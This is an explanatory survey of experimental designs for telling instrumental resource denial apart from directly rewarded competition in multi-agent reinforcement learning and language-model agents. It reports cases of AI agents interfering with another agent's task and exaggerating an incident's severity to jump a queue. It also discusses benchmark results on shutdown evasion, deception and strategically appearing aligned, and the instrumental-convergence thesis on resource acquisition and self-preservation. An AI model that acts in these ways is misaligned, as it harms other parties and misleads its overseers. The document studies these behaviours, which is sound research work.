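# Experimental designs that separate instrumental resource denial from directly rewarded competition

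## What it means to deny a resource for instrumental reasons

In the study of artificial agents, resource denial is an act that reduces another agent's access to a resource by more than the actor's own use takes away. Locking an orchard is denial in this sense, but eating the last apple is not. Hoarding, a related behavior, means holding more of a resource than the agent can use for its goal in the time it has. Both can arise when researchers train several agents in a shared environment, and the same act can have very different causes. An agent may lock the orchard because its designers rewarded it when its rival went hungry, because locking the orchard leaves more apples for its own use, or because training left it with a habit of locking gates. Distinguishing these causes requires some vocabulary, mostly from reinforcement learning.

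### Two agents and one food patch

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes some of its environment's state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The designer writes the reward function, which determines the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

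The usual model for several agents is the Markov game. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given all the agents' actions, and a reward function and discount factor for each agent. An agent's reward may depend on every agent's actions, so the designer can choose whether to make it depend on a rival's result. An independent reward depends only on the agent's own result, while a relative reward falls when the rival does better, even if the agent's own result is unchanged.

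Training aims to increase the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards over an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. A reward two steps away counts for 25% of its value when γ is 0.5 and 81% when γ is 0.9.

Now put two agents, A and B, at a patch of ten apples behind a gate. Each can eat one apple per step. A can also spend a step shutting the gate, which keeps B out for good. (This is a stripped-down cousin of Gathering, a research game in which two agents collect apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam.) A's reward is one point for each apple that A eats. If A leaves the gate open, the two split the patch and A eats five apples in five steps. If A shuts the gate at once, B gets one apple in that first step and A eats the other nine afterwards. With γ = 0.9 the open gate gives A a return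 of 4.10 and the shut gate 5.51. Denial is the better policy, although the reward function never refers to B. (With γ below about 0.79 it stops being better: the extra apples come too late to make up for the wait.)

Two changes to the picture matter for everything that follows. The patch could refill instantly and go on for ever, so that B's eating costs A nothing. Or the designer could give A a relative reward, A's apples minus B's. The returns, again with γ = 0.9, come out like this:

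| Patch | A's reward | Return with gate open | Return with gate shut at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten apples | A's apples | 4.10 | 5.51 |
| Ten apples | A's apples minus B's | 0 | 4.51 |
| Endless | A's apples | 10 | 9 |
| Endless | A's apples minus B's | 0 | 8 |

On the ten-apple patch, both rewards favour shutting the gate, so an observer who watches A only there cannot tell which reward A was trained on. On the endless patch, the two rewards favour different actions, because an agent rewarded only for its own apples loses a meal by shutting the gate, while an agent with the relative reward still gains by it.

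### Why an ordinary goal might lead to denial

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines an action as instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective, and as convergently instrumental when it helps with a whole range of objectives. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for so many ends that agents with very different goals will tend to adopt them. Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print 2008), arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted, including a drive to acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the argument to a chess example: if the goal is to play well and more resources help, get more resources.

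Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the thesis in the form that most later writers quote. Some instrumental values raise the chance of reaching the goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include resource acquisition and self-preservation. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for these values. He notes that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent means for people in modern societies, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. They file because of what follows if they don't. An agent could likewise deny a rival food because of what the denial achieves, without having a drive to do so.

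So far this predicts that agents will gather resources, which isn't yet denial. Omohundro (2013) takes the further step most plainly in *Rational agents have universal drives*, where he argues that systems will prefer to acquire resources early, partly because early possession gives an advantage in "preventing others from using them". If others already hold the resources, he expects systems to acquire them by means that range from trade to theft and murder. On this account, denial requires a goal that consumes something, a rival who would consume it too, and an easy way to stop the rival, but not malice or a reward for the rival's loss.

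Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of the argument into theorems. Their model divides a universe into regions. The agent's utility (a score for outcomes, much like a return) is a sum of one term per region, and resources taken from one region allow more actions in the others. Suppose the agent is indifferent to some region, meaning that its utility there is the same whatever happens. If it can extract resources from that region without a net loss, and those resources make possible a better result elsewhere than it could reach without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This holds even if the agent has a weak preference about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there. The model also predicts that the agent will trade with whoever lives in the region, but only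 while trade yields more than force.

These theorems establish that the agent takes resources. The inhabitants of the stripped region go short because the agent used up what was there, which is ordinary consumption under the definition above. The model has no second agent competing for the same stock, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave such cases to future work. The claim about rivals is still a conjecture. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that for most reward functions it tends to be optimal to keep more options open, and they conjectured that optimal policies with a discount factor near 1 tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes this conjecture and objects that it comes without extended argument. There is some evidence from simulation. Harris reports in *Summary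 of the sequence* that agents whose final goals did not compete still tended, on average, to become competitive in how they valued intermediate states, at least in the settings studied. This finding concerns how much a position is worth to each agent, and an agent can do worse in a state without anybody having acted to bring that about.

Thorstad's main objection is that Bostrom's formulation joins two claims, that certain means would help with many goals and that agents will therefore pursue them, and the second doesn't follow from the first. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he has other goals too. So a calculation like the one in the table can show that denial would be useful to A, but only A's behaviour can show that A does it. How useful denial is also depends on the set-up. *Will artificial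 agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats money, energy and compute as sources of power but calls it an idealization that such resources help with *any* end, and apples have far fewer uses than money. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with randomly selected desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance. Shutting the gate seems to be such a choice, since it makes B's next move irrelevant. But according to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering others can close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Bostrom warns that the reasons to acquire resources may weaken when an agent competes with others of similar power, and that nobody fully understands the strategic issues involved. Two equally capable agents at one patch are in that situation, so an experiment that finds no denial there does not refute the thesis.

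### Explanations for a shut gate

Suppose an experimenter sees A shut the gate and B go hungry. At least six explanations are open.

1. Directly rewarded competition. A's reward function contains a term for B's loss, for A's standing relative to B, for the act of shutting, or for the stock that A holds. The mirror image of this exists in the literature: Franzmeyer and colleagues reward a helper agent for the number or variety of states that another agent can reach, and in one of their grid worlds the helper can hold a door open so that the other gets to an apple. Reverse the sign of that reward and the helper has a direct reason to keep the door shut.
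2. Instrumental denial. Shutting the gate helps A only by raising its later success at a goal that does not mention B.
3. A learned taste for denial. A tends to shut gates even where this is neither rewarded nor useful.
4. A by-product of consumption. A ate a lot, or stood at the patch while eating, and B went short as a result. In the case of the gate, perhaps it swings shut behind anyone who walks in.
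5. Error or exploration noise. Agents in training try actions at random in order to learn what they lead to, and a half-trained policy does many pointless things.
6. Acting out a scene. This one applies to language models, which have learned from human writing how texts go on. If the prompt describes two bitter rivals and the last crate of food, then a character who locks the crate away is a likely continuation, whatever the model would gain by it.

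More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A may have discovered the gate through exploration, kept shutting it because that brought apples, and ended up with a habit. Hoarding is also hard to interpret because a stock that looks useless to an observer may still be useful to the agent. Bostrom points out that an agent with the goal of making just 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had really made them.

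### What "the reward pays for it" can mean

People who argue about such cases often say that denial is rewarded, or that it is not. "Rewarded" can mean either that the reward function contains a term for denial or that denial raised the return during training. In the first row of the table, only the second is true.

The difference is easy to miss because the training algorithm responds only to the return, making actions more likely when higher returns followed them. On the ten-apple patch, returns are higher when A shuts the gate, so training strengthens gate-shutting, much as it would if the designer had added a small bonus for the act. A definition of instrumental denial should therefore include denial that training reinforced, or it would exclude nearly every case in which an agent learned the behaviour in the ordinary way. But the absence of B from the reward function does not show that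 the agent denies B food *in order to* eat more. Reinforcement could equally have produced a policy that shuts the gate when apples are scarce or one that shuts any gate it sees. Both get a return of 5.51 on the ten-apple patch, so training there does not favour either.

A trained agent can adopt the cruder policy of pursuing a resource for its own sake, even if the resource was only a means during training. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent was trained to open chests with keys. In environments with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that capable language models would go wrong so simply, and reports that GPT-4o called key-hoarding counterproductive when he described the game to it. That answer is much better evidence of what the model can explain than of what it would do after being trained on keys.

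A statement such as "the agent learned instrumental denial" can therefore express any of three claims, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the agent learned denial without a reward term for it. An audit of the reward function and a record of the behaviour are enough to support this claim. The well-known hide-and-seek agents, which learned to lock objects away from their opponents, are usually cited for a claim of this kind. It does not establish whether the agent denies the resource out of habit or as a means to an end.

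A stronger claim is that A denies the resource only when doing so is useful, even in new situations. For example, A shuts the gate when the patch is small and leaves it open when the patch is endless, including for sizes and layouts it did not meet in training. The test needs new sizes and layouts because, if A trained on both patches, training reinforced shutting the gate on one and leaving it open on the other, and A may have learned just two habits and a cue to choose between them.

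The strongest evidence for instrumental denial is that it appears for goals under which training never reinforced it. Suppose A has a held-out goal, one it never trained on, such as collecting the water that also lies behind the gate. If A shuts the gate when water is short, past rewards for shutting it to secure water can't explain the behavior, and the case that A is reasoning from ends to means becomes much stronger. This result also bears most directly on the instrumental convergence thesis, which is a claim about many goals. The condition is hard to meet with language models because their training text is full of people keeping scarce things from one another for all kinds of purposes.

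Denial that stops when it is no longer useful suggests an instrumental motive, while denial that continues suggests a learned preference for denial itself, but neither pattern is conclusive. An agent that keeps shutting the gate to a patch that never runs out may prefer to shut it, or may not have noticed that the patch never runs out. Its persistence is evidence of a preference only if it could have known. Sensitivity to usefulness is also a matter of degree, since a policy can respond to scarcity and still shut the gate more often than scarcity warrants.

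An agent that has learned a taste for denying resources poses a different risk from one that denies them for instrumental reasons. The learned taste may do damage even where denial helps nobody, including the agent, and making the resource plentiful won't remove it. Different training might, and there is no particular reason to expect the same taste in an agent with another training history. Instrumental denial should fade when the rival's consumption no longer hinders the agent, so it would look harmless in a well-supplied test. It should return wherever the agent's goal, a scarce resource and an easy way to exclude the rival occur together, including in situations nobody tested. Bostrom illustrates the general lesson with an agent that computes decimals of pi and cooperates only as long as cooperation yields more decimals. He also expects more intelligent agents to recognise such reasons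 more often. If he is right, a weak agent leaving the gate open is little evidence of what a stronger agent with the same goal would do.

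## Measuring denial apart from ordinary taking

When B goes hungry beside A, part of the loss is ordinary, because A ate some of the food. To study denial, an experimenter has to separate that part from the rest. Ecologists face the same problem and have names for the two parts. As *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude* defines them, exploitation competition occurs when others consume or control a resource and so leave less of it, while interference competition occurs when interactions with others reduce access to a resource that is still there. Shutting a gate is interference. (A hoard would count as exploitation, since the hoarder controls the stock, so the ecologists' line and the one between taking and denial don't quite coincide.)

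One way to separate denial from ordinary taking is by subtraction. *Factor in Fear* describes a ten-day experiment on spadefoot toad tadpoles in which some competed only through the food they ate and others could also interfere with one another. The difference in growth between the two treatments is the effect of interference. The same subtraction works for artificial agents, but simpler measures are more common, and each has a different flaw.

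### Counting acts, losses and options

How often A does something hostile is easiest to record. In the Gathering game, for instance, researchers count how often agents use their beam. Counting hits is better, because a shot may hit nobody. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used a similar measure in a game where apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby. An agent caught in a beam leaves the game for 25 steps, and neither the shooter nor the target receives any direct reward or penalty. The "peace" metric is the average number of agents not in this time-out. Late in training, agents hit one another more and more often, so peace fell steadily. Meanwhile, the group's harvest rose, eventually to slightly above its original level, because agents in time-out weren't eating and the apples had time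 to regrow.

Counting acts of interference can also both overstate and understate harm. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, ran pairs of language-model agents on a simulated queue of security incidents. Each agent had one incident to resolve before a deadline and needed a shared slot to do it. Kanchi checked by simulation that both could finish with two rounds to spare, so every missed deadline was avoidable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 episodes, but the other agent missed its deadline in only 15 of them. In a further set of runs, a second model blocked all such interference, but one agent still missed its deadline because its rival jumped the queue by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which a count of attacks on the other agent's incident would not include.

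Counting what the rival lost avoids these errors, but the total also includes whatever A ate and sometimes losses the rival caused itself. When Perolat and colleagues gave a beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent held a small territory and harvested more than the others. The other eleven did worse largely because they depleted the rest of the map, so the gap between their harvest and the shooter's does not measure what the shooter denied them. A similar problem arises in ecology. *Coexistence via Resource Partitioning Fails to Generate an Increase in Community Function* suggests that the standard competition coefficients for two species of ciliate overstate how much they compete through food, because the coefficients also include interference.

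A can also take away B's options. A drop in the number of states B can reach could reveal this kind of denial even when B's goal is unknown. Franzmeyer and colleagues reward a helper agent based on the number of states another agent can reach. When there are too many states to count, they use the entropy of the future state, which is higher when more states are about equally likely. But the count gives every state the same weight. In one of their grid worlds, the only apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. Few states are reachable from a dead end, so a helper that looked only a few steps ahead stood in the entrance and kept the other agent out. This kept more states within the other agent's reach but denied it the apple.

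Reachability also does not measure whether B's own actions affect where it ends up. For example, if B can step onto any of four cells, but A then picks B up and drops it on one of the four at random, B can still end up on any of them, but its choice makes no difference. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, therefore measure empowerment, the mutual information between B's actions and the state some steps later. This is roughly how much knowing B's actions helps predict the later state. Empowerment is two bits when B has four equally likely moves that lead to four different cells, and zero when A drops B on one of them at random.

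Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help a user in small grid worlds, then compared a bystander's empowerment beside the trained assistant with its empowerment beside one that moved at random. When the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, the bystander lost empowerment in 96% of layouts if the assistant was rewarded for advancing the user's inferred goal, and in 27% if it was rewarded for the user's empowerment. Neither reward included a term for the bystander. The measure also captures losses that a count of hostile acts would miss, as when an assistant that could only push boxes stayed on the bystander's goal. However, any shortfall from the random baseline, however small, counts as a loss, so sampling noise alone would produce one in about half of the layouts for an assistant with no effect. Several of the other conditions gave rates between 43% and 61%, which are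 hard to interpret without a test against that noise.

### Counterfactual deprivation

The comparison that Yang and colleagues make has the right form for denial too. It runs the same world twice with one agent exchanged. For a resource, the quantity to compare is the rival's intake, and the replacement should be an agent that takes only what it uses. Counterfactual deprivation is then

D = E[B's intake beside the take-only agent] − E[B's intake beside the real A],

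where E stands for the average over many episodes. If B gets 8 units beside the take-only agent and 3 beside the real one, the deprivation is 8 − 3 = 5 units. Suppose B would get 12 units with nobody else there. Then A's presence costs B 9 units, of which 4 are ordinary competition and 5 are denial.

On the ten-apple patch, B eats five apples if the gate stays open and one if it is shut immediately, so the deprivation is 4. This loss isn't just a result of A's ordinary consumption, because A could eat the other nine apples only while B was locked out. The take-only agent should therefore match the real agent's speed and appetite, not the total it ends up eating. Matching the total would leave out any denial that gains the agent food.

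There are several ways to build the replacement:

- A hand-written forager is simple, but a clumsy one leaves too much food for B and inflates the deprivation. Comparing what the forager and the real agent each eat when alone will expose this.
- The real agent with its denying action disabled has the right skills. Kanchi's experiment included such a condition, in which a monitor refused every action on the other agent's incident. Beside Sonnet 4.5, missed deadlines fell from 15 in 40 episodes to none, so the deprivation was 15 deadlines per 40 episodes. A disabled agent may waste moves on a dead button, though, or find another route. Two other models still exaggerated their own incidents' severity under the monitor.
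- A policy trained alone has had no rival to exclude. But Perolat and colleagues found that a lone agent learned to harvest sustainably. B may do better beside such a restrained agent than beside an ordinary competitor, which would again inflate the result.

The random policy that Yang and colleagues chose as their reference is harder to justify here. In one of their layouts, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the trained assistant learned to leave the box where it was. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so the trained one scores as disempowering. Yang and colleagues call this a case of omission. The loss would be zero if the reference were an assistant that leaves boxes alone.

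The same choice arises in the philosophy of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a chosen default action, which needn't be doing nothing. For a drug, the natural default is a placebo. They also separate harm from benefit, for a reason that also applies to measuring denial. If a disease kills half of untreated patients, one treatment might cure 60% and do nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, but the second treatment kills some patients who would have lived without it, one in ten of all those treated.

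Average deprivation can hide the same thing. An agent that leaves B six units worse off in half of the episodes and six units better off in the other half has an average deprivation of zero. The experimenter can expose the losses by taking the difference for each episode, setting negative values to zero, and then averaging. A simulator makes this possible because it can replay an episode from the same start and random seed with the comparison agent instead. The pairing is imperfect because once the agents act differently, the same random numbers may determine different events, and chance alone then produces some positive differences. Comparing pairs of take-only runs with different seeds gives an idea of how large these differences can get.

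*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) objects that the plain counterfactual comparison recognises only but-for causes, those without which the outcome would not have occurred. This becomes a practical problem with three or more agents. If A and C both stand ready to shut the gate, replacing either one alone changes nothing, so each has a deprivation of zero while B starves. The remedy is to replace the agents one at a time and then all together. The joint deprivation can be negative. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam for all agents and retrained them, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, so the average agent may well have been better off with the shooting.

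B's learning can also distort the measured deprivation. If B has learned to avoid A's gate, it may keep avoiding it even after the harmless take-only agent replaces A, which would make the estimate too low. Retraining B from scratch alongside the take-only agent gives a second estimate, and the difference between the two shows how much of the denial works through deterrence.

Even a perfect measurement of deprivation does not establish the motive. If the patch is endless and the episode lasts 20 steps, shutting the gate deprives B of 19 apples, far more than on the ten-apple patch, although A gains nothing by it.

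### Stock beyond usable need

Hoarding can be measured in a similar way. At any moment, the excess is

max(0, stock held − the most the agent could still use).

An agent that holds 9 apples, eats one per step and has 4 steps left has 5 more apples than it can eat. Some of this excess may be accidental. If apples come in crates of five, a take-only agent may also end up with one too many, so its excess should be subtracted: 5 − 1 = 4.

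Usable need is hard to define because a reserve is useful when supply is uncertain, and an agent that doesn't know when the episode will end can't know how much is too much. The experimenter should therefore set a ceiling on usable need before seeing the data, at the most the agent could use in the worst case it has reason to expect. Some environments have no such ceiling. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes two test games called Territory, in which players claim resources. A claimed resource becomes active after 100 steps and then gives its holder an average reward of 0.01 per step. Since every extra resource adds reward, no stock is excessive until the last 100 steps, when a new claim can no longer become active in time. A measure of hoarding could therefore detect only those late claims.

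Excess stock and deprivation can also occur separately. In the Territory games, two hits from a player's other beam permanently destroy a resource, which can deprive a rival without adding to anyone's stock. Resources also act as walls, so a player may destroy one to open a passage rather than to deprive a rival. On a patch that never runs out, A could accumulate apples without depriving B. An experiment on hoarding should report both excess stock and deprivation.

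### Controls for capability

Controls help in interpreting the level of deprivation. Deprivation close to zero may mean that the agent had no tendency to deny resources or that it was unable to, and some of a high level may come from random behaviour.

Agents can commit many hostile acts by chance. In the game that Perolat and colleagues built, agents choose among eight actions, so one that picks at random fires about 125 times in an episode of 1,000 steps if nobody hits it. A trained agent that fires 60 times in such an episode is firing less than a random one would. Even at the end of exploration, a tenth of the agents' training actions were still random, enough for about a dozen shots per episode.

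For deprivation, a purely random policy is a poor baseline because it also eats badly, and B may do better beside it than beside the take-only agent. A fairer baseline is a take-only agent that also fires at random moments, as often as the real one does. At the other end of the scale, the experimenter can train a copy of the agent with a direct reward for starving B. With invented numbers that continue the example above, the results might be:

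| Who is beside B | B's intake | Deprivation |
|---|---|---|
| Take-only agent | 8 | 0 |
| Take-only agent that fires at random | 7 | 1 |
| Real agent | 3 | 5 |
| Copy rewarded for starving B | 1 | 7 |

Random shots would account for only one of the five units lost, so most of the loss would depend on when the real agent fires and at whom. The last row shows that this kind of agent can deny B resources. If even the copy rewarded for starving B had left B with 8 units, a zero from the real agent would be no evidence about its tendencies.

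The policy trained alone also provides a baseline here. When placed with B, it may occasionally fire its beam because firing barely reduces its reward and training never removed the habit. These shots can't be a learned response to rivals, and an experimenter should expect about as many of these from an agent that did train with rivals.

Agents can also stop using an ability during training without losing it. In the apple game, agents at first learned to stop firing because it gained them nothing while apples were plentiful. They started firing again once they harvested well enough to make apples scarce. Agents tested at the end of the first phase would have been peaceful, though still able to fire.

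A language model that never interferes may not have decided against interfering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never interfered in Kanchi's early runs of the incident queue, but it returned no text on more than 90% of calls, so Kanchi does not treat its zeros as evidence of restraint. A model may also have a tool without considering it. In Kanchi's main experiment, no agent interfered unless the prompt listed the action. Directly instructing the model to perform the denying act in a separate run would at least show whether it can find and use the tool.

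### Scores for what language models write

Many tests of instrumental behaviour in language models include no rival. InstrumentalEval (He et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 76 written tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. The model is asked how it would handle them, including any steps that humans might not notice. A judge model scores the reply from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows instrumental behaviour, and replies that score 0.5 or more count as instrumental.

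*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to test an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, 25.0% of its replies counted as instrumental, and this rose to 38.2% after training on people's preferences between answers. During the reinforcement learning that followed, on tasks such as mathematics and code where a program can check the answer, the rate peaked at 46.1% near step 200 and fell to 11.8% by the end. Between the first stage and the last, 13 tasks changed from instrumental to non-instrumental and three changed the other way, so the overall drop is unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were chosen.

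The choice of judge is a bigger worry. The scores above come from GPT-4o, and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with it on about 69% of the labels on average, with a low of 55% near step 200 and a high of 88% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues call this moderate agreement and advise caution about the absolute rates. The problem may be worse, because the agreement figures are close to what they would be if Gemini had never labelled a reply instrumental. Agreement would then equal 100% minus GPT-4o's instrumental rate, which it does exactly at ten of the 16 stages and to within four percentage points at the other six. Either Gemini found almost no instrumental reasoning at any stage or something went wrong with its scoring, and in both cases only GPT-4o's labels support the rise and fall.

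The fall also needs a capability control. Alparslan and colleagues capped each reply at 1,024 units, presumably tokens, and a model that has learned to reason at length may reach that cap before it proposes anything.

The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short ending to each InstrumentalEval prompt and tested several versions of the Qwen3 model. One version had a rate of 81.69% when the ending urged it to finish its task without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed, and 2.82% when the ending called for transparency and compliance. Hoscilowicz uses terms such as "shutdown avoidance" as labels for groups of outputs and does not infer drives from them.

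That reading is sensible, and it rules out using the scores to measure denial. None of the six categories is about a contested resource. More importantly, the model only writes a reply, and nothing happens to anyone. If the reply proposes cutting the sceptics' speaking time, the judge may well give it a high score, but the sceptics don't lose any time. There is no intake to compare, so counterfactual deprivation is undefined. The benchmark measures the reasoning that a model expresses when asked to describe its plans.

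A test of denial needs to give the model a tool that changes an environment containing a second agent, and it should measure denial from the event log. Kanchi's detector applied a fixed rule to the log, with no judge model. An action counted as interference if the system permitted it, the resource belonged to the other agent, and the action changed that resource's state. Qwen3-Coder interfered in three of ten episodes in one condition, but it returned text on fewer than one call in ten, so a judge that read its answers would have had almost nothing to score.

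## Checking what the reward pays for and what each explanation predicts

Directly rewarded competition is the easiest explanation for a measured deprivation to check, because an experimenter who trained A can run A's reward function on any episode, including invented ones. It makes sense to check this explanation first. If A is rewarded for B's loss, then A's success in causing that loss is not evidence of instrumental denial, even if A's method is ingenious.

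### The audit

An experimenter can take a recorded episode and list A's own result: each apple it ate, the step at which it ate it, and any penalties for its own moves. The experimenter then edits the record so that only B's result changes, or only the stock that A holds, and recomputes A's return with the code used in training. If the return changes, the reward depends directly on something other than A's own result.

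Suppose A eats five apples in five steps on the ten-apple patch. In one version of the record B also eats five, and in another B eats none. An independent reward gives A a return of 4.10 in both versions. The relative reward, A's apples minus B's, gives A a return of 0 in the first version and 4.10 in the second.

The edit must leave A's own result unchanged. In a real episode where B ate less, A might well eat more later, which would raise its return even under an independent reward. Holding A's result fixed rules out this instrumental effect, so any remaining change in A's return comes from the reward's direct dependence on B's result. A later section uses causal graphs to make this distinction exact.

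The number to audit is the one that reaches the learning algorithm, because the code in between often rescales or centres rewards. Suppose it subtracts the average of the two agents' rewards from each. A then learns from

r_A − (r_A + r_B)/2 = (r_A − r_B)/2,

which is a relative reward, although the environment paid each agent only for its own apples. Subtracting an average does no harm when A can't influence it. Here A can, by shutting the gate on B.

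It also helps to recompute some logged returns from the listed reward terms. If the sums don't match the log, the list is incomplete.

### Where pay for denial can hide

Some reward functions reward agents for holding stock because stock looks like progress. The Territory games from the previous section do this, since every claimed resource keeps giving its holder reward. One way to test for this is to add ten apples to A's store after its last chance to eat. If A's return rises, the reward function rewards hoarding directly.

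The rule that ends an episode can also reward A for harming B, even though it isn't part of the reward function. Suppose A loses 0.01 points per step and the episode ends when B starves. Starving B 100 steps earlier then raises A's total reward by 1 point, even if A eats the same apples at the same times. The audit detects this only if it recomputes the whole episode with the ending rule applied.

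In a different case, A's own rewards stop once A runs out of something. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) analysed a single agent whose rewards accumulate in a budget and whose episode ends when the budget reaches zero. The designer asks only for the highest total reward and states no preference about risk. But the value of any action has two parts. The immediate reward encourages gambling because the agent can't lose more than its remaining budget. The future rewards encourage caution because the agent collects them only if its budget doesn't run out.

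In their example of gambling, an assistant answers a person's questions, and the budget is that person's patience. A moderate answer has an expected reward of 7, and an extreme one, which occasionally goes terribly wrong, has 4.5. With one answer left and a budget of 10, the assistant can't lose more than 10, so the expected rewards become 8 and 9, and the extreme answer is now the better choice. In the same way, an agent on its last move with almost no budget left could stop being deterred by what it would otherwise lose by blocking a rival.

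For hoarding, the second part matters more. Suppose A earns a point per step, two steps remain, and A must have a unit of food to reach the last one. It finds a unit with probability 0.5. With an empty store it expects 1.5 points, and with one spare unit it gets 2. The spare unit is therefore worth half a point, although the reward has no term for stock. This reward still passes the audit, because an unused reserve doesn't change A's points and the motive for keeping one is instrumental. An experimenter who overlooks this motive will predict that A has no reason to hoard, and will then mistake insurance for a learned taste. Running the same test without the food requirement shows how much of the hoarding was insurance.

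Ranking can also reward competition directly. An experimenter may train twenty agents with independent rewards and keep the five highest scorers, either to study or to use as parents of the next generation. If the twenty competed with one another, an agent that gave up one point to make a rival lose ten can improve its rank despite lowering its own score. The selection step therefore needs a separate check, in which the experimenter changes a rival's score and sees whether agent A is still selected. Scoring every candidate alongside the same fixed partners, who are not candidates themselves, removes the problem.

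With language models, the experimenter often gives no reward during the test, and the prompt sets the goal. A running score for both agents, or a word such as "opponent", can turn a task about gathering food into a contest. To check for this, the experimenter can compare two prompts that differ only in whether they show B's score. Changing the value of the score is harder to interpret, because the model may also infer from a high score for B that little food remains. These comparisons cannot show what the model's earlier training rewarded, so an audit of a commercial model is always partial.

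### Hide-and-seek and Survivor

Two well-known demonstrations of agents keeping things from each other look quite different after an audit. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. During the first 40% of an episode, the seekers can't move and neither team gets any reward. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in over ramps. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Only the team that locks an object can unlock it.

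The hiders' ramp locking is resource denial, since it deprives the seekers of ramps that the hiders don't climb themselves. The locking isn't directly rewarded, because editing a record so that a ramp is locked but the same agents see each other changes neither team's reward. The main part of the audit can't be carried out, however, because it requires changing the seekers' result while holding the hiders' result fixed, and both depend only on whether any hider is in view. The hiders lock the ramps to make the seekers fail, so the locking falls outside instrumental denial as defined here, which requires a goal defined without reference to the rival.

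A variant in the appendix adds food for the hiders, who still lock the ramps away and build their fort around the food. Even with the food, the hiders' reward depends directly on what the seekers see, because food earns reward only while no seeker sees a hider, and the original reward stays in place.

In another variant, the seekers earn 3 points for each food pellet they collect, and the hiders' reward is the negative of the seekers' reward. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build large forts around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This strategy is more striking than locking ramps, but the denial is directly rewarded. Each pellet the seekers eat lowers the hiders' reward by 3 points, and the hiders have no other source of reward.

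The second demonstration comes from *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which tests a training method for large populations in a game called Survivor. Hundreds of agents share 160 pieces of food. An agent gains 5 points for eating a piece and loses 0.1 for attacking another agent, 1 for dying and 0.01 for each step. On average, 227 agents survived in a population of 230, and 490 survived in a population of 630. In the larger population, agents far from the food attacked others. The game has other rewards besides these, so it is not a good example of agents accepting a penalty to harm rivals only when food is short.

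But under another term of the reward, an agent *earns* 1 point for attacking another as part of a group. A group attack therefore raises an agent's reward even when its food stays the same, so Survivor fails the audit. The pattern of attacks also fits the bonus better than it fits competition for food. The attackers were mostly near the walls, out of sight of the food, where removing a rival would gain them little to eat. Khan and colleagues describe these agents as forming teams and so maximising the group's reward.

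Adding up the payments points the same way. The average reward with 230 agents was 946. All the food together is worth 800, so no single agent could have earned that much, and the figure must be a total for the population. Even as a total, it exceeds what the food could pay. The rest must have come from the group bonus or from a payment that the description leaves out. (The training objective adds a complication of its own. It is the sum of all agents' rewards, which on paper makes a victim's losses count against the attack.)

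Farama's *Gather*, an open-source environment with 495 agents, is a cleaner version. It also gives a reward of 5 for eating food and penalties of 0.1 for attacking, 1 for dying and 0.01 per step. It adds 0.5 for striking food, which an agent must hit several times before eating, but nothing for striking or killing another agent. What happens to rivals therefore affects an agent's reward only through its own food, attacks and survival. A single attack kills, so killing a rival increases the killer's expected reward if it brings more than 0.1/5 = 0.02 extra pieces of food on average. Farama writes that agents may attack each other to monopolise food when it is scarce, but gives no data to support this expectation.

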